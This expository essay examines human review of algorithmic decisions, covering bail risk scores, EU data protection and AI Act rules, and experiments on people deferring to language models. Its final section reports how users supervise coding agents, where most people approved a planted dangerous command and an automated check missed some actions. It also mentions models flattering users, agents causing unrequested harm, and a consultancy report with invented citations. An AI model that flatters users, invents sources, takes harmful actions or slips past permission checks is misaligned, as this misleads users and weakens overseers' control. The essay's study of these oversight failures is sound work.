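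In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and presumed that defendants at low or moderate risk should not have to put up money. Stevenson found in an earlier study that judges changed their practice at first and then largely returned to their old habits. Algorithm aversion, in which people lose faith in a score after seeing its mistakes, may not explain this, because judges seldom learn whether a defendant they detained would have behaved well and so have little chance to see those mistakes. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the presumption for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white ones. This resembles the selective adherence seen in the Dutch experiments, but in real bail decisions.

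Researchers disagree about whether judges' overrides improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than chance in their overrides. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it did not have.

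*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, generally made better decisions on cash bail than the algorithm alone would have. In this randomised trial, the court gave the judge the risk assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. Having the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms, and both faced the problem that nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The findings are compatible if some judges or some algorithms are much better than others.

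### Why the results differ

People in these studies had very different chances to notice a bad score and different reasons to act on one:

| Who decided | Other evidence they had | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits officials | The file and the parent's documents, but no reasons for the score | Less money recovered for the office |
| Green and Chen's participants | A short profile | None |
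| Allegheny screeners | The caller's account and family records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
| Judges in Virginia and Kentucky | The case file and the lawyers' arguments | Possible blame if a defendant reoffends |

Independent evidence probably matters most. Green and Chen's participants had little information that the model lacked, so they had few good grounds for overruling it and could not tell when they should. Allegheny's screeners had independent evidence from the telephone call. But evidence helps only people who know how to use it, and the 90% of bail judges mostly used theirs badly, although they had more information than the algorithm.

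Experience is a less reliable safeguard than it appears, because officials may learn little from years of decisions if they never find out which were wrong. Many of the screeners in the Allegheny study had screened calls before the tool existed, so they already knew how to judge a report without it. Newer staff who have always seen a score first might find it harder to notice when it is wrong, much as Bainbridge feared for later operators of automated plants.

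Workload affects how much of the available evidence people read. Dutch officials examined flagged files as capacity allowed, and a screener must decide while other calls are waiting. None of these studies varied the workload, so they cannot show how quickly judgement worsens under pressure, as it did among hurried pilots in the cockpit experiments.

Incentives can push a decision in either direction. A judge may be named in the newspapers if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but she will probably hear nothing more if she jails a harmless person. In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that a recommendation for leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases, and she suggested that it gave them cover if something went wrong. Such a judge uses the score to protect herself, whether or not she believes it. Dutch officials, by contrast, had an incentive to be strict,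 because their office had to recover money and clearing a file recovered none.

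## Human review written into law, 1995–2026

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. At least on a literal reading, it did not cover the Dutch benefits model, because officials examined every file the model flagged. The rule began as Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which followed the French law of 1978. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counted only a few countries with a similar rule before the directive.

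Article 15 gave a person the right not to be subject to a decision that met four conditions:

- It was a decision about that person, whatever the organisation called it.
- It had legal effects or significantly affected the person.
- It was based solely on automated processing.
- The processing was meant to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work.

The European Commission, which proposed the rule, feared that organisations would decide about people from their files alone and leave them no influence over the outcome. It also feared that officials would trust machines too much. In a passage Bygrave quotes, it wrote that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate his responsibility. Article 15 was badly suited to preventing such over-trust because it covered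 only solely automated decisions. On a literal reading, a decision is no longer solely automated if an official takes part, even if he gives the machine's result too much weight.

Bygrave read "solely" less literally, because people write every program and a very strict reading would leave the article with almost nothing to cover. He thought the article covered any decision that nobody really influenced, including one that an official signed without assessing it. Even on this reading, the right was weak. Governments could leave it to each person to object, and an organisation that received a valid objection only had to review its criteria critically, not change them. A related right to know the logic of such decisions may have mattered more, because it in effect required organisations to understand and document their own programs.

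The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 kept the word "solely" but dropped the fourth condition, so its wording can also cover a program that applies fixed rules to income and rent. An organisation may still make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

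### How much a person has to do

An organisation could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) quotes two regulators that tried to prevent this. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together Europe's data protection authorities, said in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office said that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a person rubber-stamped it. Both wanted reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider all the relevant information.

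Both regulators also warned that an organisation may be making solely automated decisions if its staff agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the agreement rate is a poor target. Suppose a program gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and a manager expects reviewers to override 100 to show that they are doing their job. Even if they catch all 50 errors, their other 50 overrides will change correct decisions, leaving as many errors as there would be with no review. A better measure is how often reviewers accept wrong results, but few benefits offices could supply that figure.

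The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

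The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

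Under the ruling, a credit score can still fall under Article 22 when a loan officer makes the final decision. This comes closer to the Commission's original worry about over-trust than any earlier reading of "solely". But the court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, and a credit agency may not know how its customers use its scores. Allegheny County's child-protection screeners often departed from their scores, so a similar tool in Europe might well fall outside Article 22. The Dutch benefits model is harder to classify, because it selected files for officials to examine but did not decide the cases.

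### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of a system as well as its use. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments use for benefits, policing and border control. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who oversee it must be able to:

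- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names and describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. An assessor who could not change a wrong aged-care score, as in Australia, would not have the override power that Article 14 requires.

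The duty about automation bias is less demanding. A provider could try to meet it with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. Neither is likely to help much, since reminders had no significant effect in Linda Skitka's experiments and training helped only partly. Article 14 does not set how many wrong outputs a reviewer should catch, so a reviewer may be fully aware of the bias and still make the errors.

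The Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's pairs of students, who shared a display, did no better than students working alone. Even two people who work separately may make the same mistake about a pair of similar faces. EU or national law can also waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though a false match can do great harm when those authorities act on it.

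Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. To do so in time, it split its proposed changes to the AI Act from a larger package of digital reforms, the Digital Omnibus, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The changes were adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

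### Whether Article 22 will change

The rest of the Digital Omnibus could still change Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also proposed that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate loan decisions without showing that it had no practical alternative. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission could reply that companies had found the existing necessity test unclear.

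The Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop these changes in its first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position, which probably still leaves Article 22 unchanged. But the European Parliament had not adopted a position by then (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so the Commission's version could return in negotiations. For now the 2016 text remains in force.

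### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* describes the replacement, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' warning about rubber-stamping into law. But the new articles also allow most such decisions without consent, a contract or a special law. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

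British organisations that automate a significant decision must tell the person affected about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Protection therefore depends mainly on what that person does after the decision. Green objects that such rights rely on people already harmed by a decision to challenge it, and that many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so. For example, many of the people Michigan accused of fraud never saw the questionnaire.

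Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making requires more human involvement when a system's potential impact is greater. An agency first completes an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the system may decide alone. At the high and very high levels, the version that Green quotes requires human intervention at specific points and a final decision "made by a human". This requirement avoids the argument over "solely" because it applies however little automation the agency uses, but it does not prevent the person from accepting every recommendation.

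The United States has no general federal right to human review. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, trained human oversight and a way to appeal. The guidance applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision, whether or not a person oversees it. It therefore covers many risk scores that Article 22, read literally, would not. However, senior agency officials can waive individual safeguards.

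US states have also passed laws on human review. Washington's 2020 law on face recognition requires "meaningful human review" of government decisions with serious effects. The reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decisions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as building stronger frameworks that include human review. He warns that lawmakers may assume a person is exercising judgement just because that person is present.

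American courts have also treated discretion as a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and said that judges must use their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, since a score that never changes a sentence cannot improve one. A score could still reassure a judge about a sentence she already favours, but that benefit is small compared with the risk of bias.

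### Ben Green's survey of 41 policies

*Loomis* was one of 41 documents that Green examined. They comprised 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by what they asked of people:

| Approach | Documents |
|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 |
| Emphasise that a person keeps discretion | 14 |
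| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 |

None of the seven documents in the last group defined "meaningful" precisely. Between them, they suggested that a reviewer should be able to understand how the algorithm works, override it, and consider the other evidence instead of depending on its output.

Green first objects that people cannot do these things reliably. Judges and lay participants who were free to override a score mostly did so in ways that made decisions worse. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand an algorithm sometimes made people trust its wrong advice more. London police officers who checked matches from a live face-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were.

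This is strong evidence against assuming that review works, but Green goes too far when he treats failure as nearly universal. He acknowledged that Allegheny's screeners had overridden many wrong scores, and later randomised trials in child protection and on cash bail were more encouraging. Reviewers who are bad at spotting a program's errors may still decide better with it than without it, as people did on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. An agency deciding whether to give officials a score may therefore have good reason to do so.

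Green's second objection is that a promise of human review makes a faulty system seem acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". Green argues that if officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. The cases he uses to illustrate the effect, such as Austria's, do not show whether agencies would have given up their algorithms without the promise of human review, so the size of the effect is unknown.

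### Who takes the blame

Human review also gives an organisation someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447. The term also fits the Uber operator in Arizona.

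Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. All three companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers for following a poor procedure. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined a detective and his commander.

The chief had a point, because a match that is right once in 25 times can still be a useful lead if detectives check it properly, which these detectives did not do. But anyone who gives officers a tool that is usually wrong can expect some of them to skip the check eventually, so the people who chose the tool can be blamed along with the detectives. Article 26 of the AI Act may help here, since an employer that gave its reviewers no training or time would have failed in its own duty.

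### Reasons to keep a right to review

Some defences of human review, such as the appeal to dignity, do not depend on people catching errors. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that Article 22 protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, accept that automated systems can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than people, but note that EU law restricts them anyway. Evidence about error rates cannot refute the dignity argument, just as it cannot refute Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges. But the argument does count against token review, because an official who approves a case in two seconds shows little respect for the person concerned.

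Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued in 2020 that justice to individuals requires human judgement. Any rule or score treats people alike if they share the features its designers chose, but a person may differ in a way nobody foresaw. The same year, the law professor Aziz Huq responded to arguments of this kind that people need a well-designed and accurate system more than a general right to a human decision. The disagreement matters less where a decision requires only a calculation, because individual judgement can add little.

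Appeals give a reviewer new evidence from the person affected, which routine oversight does not. The Massachusetts woman with the funeral savings, for example, could explain what the computer match had missed. Because officials hearing appeals do not need to detect errors unaided, experiments on automation bias are a poor guide to how well they will do. But an appeal may help only the person who brings it, as Robodebt showed.

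A third defence is accountability, since citizens can question an official and a minister can dismiss one. The FedScoop commentary *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* accepts this aim but argues that a reviewer may lack the information, time or support to challenge a system, so someone senior must have the power to suspend it and must answer for what it does.

### Proof before use

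Green would also move responsibility up to the agency, which would have to justify an algorithm in writing, in two steps, before using it. It would first show that the algorithm suits the decision. He would ban some uses, such as face recognition by the police. For the rest, suitability would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how accurate and fair the algorithm has proved in tests. A well-tested algorithm could largely decide routine cases alone, and he warns that too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. If the decision needs judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it.

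In the remaining cases, the agency would have to show by experiment that people decide better with the algorithm and can oversee it as planned. Green suggests testing lay participants first, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then the officials who will use the system. After launch, the agency would keep checking, for example, whether staff override scores more often for one racial group. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

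An outside body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green modeled this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The plan depends on outside approval because the internal boards that approved American computer matches had achieved little.

The tests would also be harder to run than the plan suggests. The agency needs cases with known answers, which it may not have. Estimating the share of a program's errors that reviewers catch, to within about ten percentage points, takes roughly 100 errors. If the program errs in 5% of cases, the agency would need about 2,000 cases. Planting extra errors would shorten the test but would probably make reviewers unusually alert.

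## People who take advice from language models, 2023–2026

To test a risk score, an agency needs cases with known answers for only one task. Someone who consults a language model may ask it to explain a blood test, summarise a contract and draft a complaint within an hour. The model's error rate differs between tasks, and the user isn't told what it is for any of them. Right and wrong answers alike come in fluent paragraphs with reasons attached.

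The reasons a chatbot gives for its advice can mislead a user most. A pilot who doubted a fire warning could check gauges that did not depend on the warning system. A chatbot's explanation looks like independent evidence, but it comes from the same model as the answer, so a user can read it carefully without checking the answer against anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models often produce answers that match a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. A doctor who mentions her own diagnosis when asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back.

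Older findings about hard-to-verify answers should apply well to language models, because checking a legal summary, for example, means reading the judgment. Findings about vigilance may apply less well, because Mackworth's observers waited for rare signals, whereas a chatbot's user starts the exchange and reads the reply. Omission errors also change form, since the problem is no longer a silent alarm but a summary that can leave out an important clause. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but a language model's users may never notice the failures that would make them cautious.

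### Puzzles with a chatbot that was often wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of forming one's own. They distinguish it from delegating a defined task, such as long division to a calculator. Their three experiments at the Wharton School used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the ball's price, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

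In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
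|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the model on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates their reliance, because many people give the same wrong answers unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% when the model was wrong is better evidence of reliance. If the model affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points in those cases.

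Access to the model also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers.

Even so, these people were better off with the model on average. They gained 25.2 points when it was right and lost 14.3 when it was wrong, so with the same habits they would have gained overall if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Nobody told the participants that someone had tampered with the model, and it is reasonable to expect a commercial chatbot to solve a short puzzle.

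With rewards and feedback, people rejected 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%. But rewards and feedback helped people without the AI at least as much, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 in the group without rewards. The difference between those two losses is uncertain because the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not significantly change how well people told good advice from bad.

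The experiments recorded only people's answers, so they cannot show that people stopped reasoning. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from "strong" bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. Someone who never tried the sum would look the same in Shaw and Nave's main results as someone who worked out 5 cents but believed the chatbot.

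### Errors in emissions tables

A larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of which errors people miss. In it, 2,784 online workers in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures supposedly extracted by an AI from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of table. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure above it. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

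Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. On one table, the AI's suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Many of these workers probably lacked the knowledge to judge the answer, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

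Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other workers, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence that people avoid correcting an AI when it takes effort. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions and were slightly more accurate (68% versus 66%), though a fuller statistical model showed no difference in accuracy. The extra work seems to have discouraged careless objections as well as good ones.

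Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to later performance, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference either. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Employers should be cautious about hiring sceptics on this evidence. In the scored tables, 57% of suggestions were wrong, which strongly favours sceptics. With a more accurate AI, sceptics' unnecessary corrections could outnumber the errors they caught. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it does not show whether the suggestions made anyone perform worse.

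*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task. This suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem, but the survey covered AI systems that explain their output in general, not only language models.

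### Doctors with flawed and sound advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

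Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

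The participants were experts doing a familiar task, and they had time to check. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, suggests that long shifts and reduced vigilance add to the risk, so a tired doctor on a ward might do worse. On the other hand, the patients were fictitious, so a misdiagnosis harmed nobody.

The doctors also caught many of the errors. Those given flawed advice still put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If every planted error changed the leading diagnosis, a doctor who accepted all the advice would have been right at most half the time. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

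A sister trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did have such a group. In it, 58 doctors in Pakistan with similar training diagnosed up to six cases each. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took about the same time per case. The net gain came from ordinary model output, including any mistakes it contained.

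The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* describes an earlier American trial, from October 2024, that found the same pattern, though the chatbot helped doctors much less. Doctors scored 74% without a chatbot and 76% with one, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors who could have copied a better answer often did not, which suggests disuse or poor questions more than over-trust.

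An essay in *JAMA* in August 2026 concluded that supervision by doctors may make some care worse, Medical Economics reports. It argued that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, AI alone also does better than the two together. That agrees with the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues. But in a written case, somebody has already done part of the doctor's job by choosing which findings to include. A model that does well on such cases may do less well with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

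### Detection rates after routine AI use

Doctors who accept good advice every day may become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software, an image-recognition system rather than a language model, marks possible growths on the video.

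They compared 1,443 examinations performed without AI, some in the three months before the software arrived and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, though Bengio and colleagues describe this as a 6% drop.

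The study was observational and did not compare these centres with any that never adopted the software, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may search less thoroughly. Only 19 endoscopists took part, all of them experienced, so the result provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

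Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen. If so, their detection rate might recover soon after the software was removed. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by assigning some centres to regular unaided sessions and testing all the doctors without AI several times over a year.

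Evidence that language models erode skill is even weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use the tools more.

### Which remedies have worked

Explanations sometimes backfired in experiments before 2025, but newer work suggests that their effect depends on their form. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists improved most when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more to check against the image than a list of diagnoses does.

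How people use an AI's explanation depends on what they already know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians tended to use the explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt it as their own. Both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view. Asking doctors to record a diagnosis first is therefore a sensible precaution, although doctors who defer less may also reject correct advice. It offers little to patients who have no diagnosis to record.

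The best evidence that a confidence display helps comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both based on the average judgement of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

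The display gave the doctors three further opinions, so it did more than change their attitude. It may work less well outside the trial. Other models can probably spot a researcher's planted error easily, but models can share weaknesses, and an error they all make would get a green light. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure helped.

A fixed warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is much weaker than a light that changes from case to case. It resembles the word "Verify" that appeared on every message in Skitka's simulator and had no significant effect. None of these trials tested such a warning on its own.

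Planted errors misled the Pakistani doctors despite their training, but every doctor in that trial had been trained, so they might have done worse without it. Trained doctors in Pakistan gained far more from a language model than the American doctors did in 2024. They also started from a much lower score and worked on different cases, so training cannot explain the whole difference.

Participants rejected wrong advice twice as often when Shaw and Nave gave them both feedback and payment, but Beck and colleagues offered a bonus without feedback and saw no effect. This suggests that feedback matters more than money, though the tasks and payments differed. Immediate feedback may be hard to provide at work, since few offices can check within seconds whether an answer was right.

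Jovchevski and colleagues want designers to add "epistemic friction", meaning prompts to reflect and reasons to doubt the recommendation. Beck's experiment shows that it matters which choice requires extra work. Workers had to do more only if they rejected a figure, which made accepting it easier. A form that required everyone to identify the row and column supporting their answer would take longer, but would not favour agreement.

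### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the system of automated penalties for job seekers, which had already cancelled some people's payments unlawfully. The department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book attributed to one of his colleagues. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field.

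He found other references to research that did not exist, and a made-up quotation attributed to a judgment in a Robodebt case. In October the department replaced the report with a version that removed the false material and disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The Associated Press reported that the firm did not answer when asked whether AI had produced the errors. The false references are typical of language models, so AI is the likely source, but the firm has not publicly explained how they got into the text.

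Someone could have caught the errors at several points. Whoever drafted the passages either did not look up the sources or did not act on what they found. Deloitte missed the errors in its review before delivery, and the department missed them when it accepted and published the report. The original version did not mention AI, so readers had no particular reason to suspect invented references.

Anyone could have done these checks in minutes, without a radiologist's skill, by searching a library catalogue for a book title or a published judgment for a quotation. People may have skipped them because they trusted the tool or Deloitte, or because each reader assumed an earlier one had done them. As with Skitka's pairs of students, an extra reader may add little when nobody has a specific task.

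The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Rudge doubted that anyone could rely on recommendations built on such foundations. Correcting the references cannot settle that dispute, because other kinds of error are harder to prove than an invented source. To find out whether the analysis was sound, someone would have to trace each conclusion back to the evidence, repeating much of the work the department had paid Deloitte to do.

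## People who supervise AI agents, 2025–2026

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. It might look for a bug in a program, edit the files and run the tests. Unlike a chatbot that only gives advice, an agent also acts, so its user has to stop a bad step before it takes effect or find it afterwards. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from programming, where the software records who approved what.

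An agent may take dozens of steps, and whether one is safe can depend on those before it. A user who starts paying attention at step 40 is like Bainbridge's plant operator, who needed time to learn the state of the process before he could control it. Many agents also ask for permission repeatedly, and nearly all the requests are harmless, so a dangerous one is a rare signal of the kind Mackworth's observers missed more often as time went on. Someone who runs several agents has to divide her attention. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people who had to do this missed failures that people with a single task caught. Agents also produce text and code faster than anyone can read it, and Norbert Wiener raised a similar worry about fast machines in 1960.

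### What users approve

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of these requests, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. But many have stopped reviewing individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

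Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more others.

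An automated check that reviews each command before it runs blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The testers had no files of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to differences between testers, since those who clicked quickly were probably more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify making the automated check the default. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Anthropic figures for real use, in which the check missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe ones.

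Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9% (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users moved towards approving actions automatically. They may have learned to focus on the moments when something looks wrong. But a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while a user who approves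 actions automatically has to interrupt to stop it. The higher rate therefore does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

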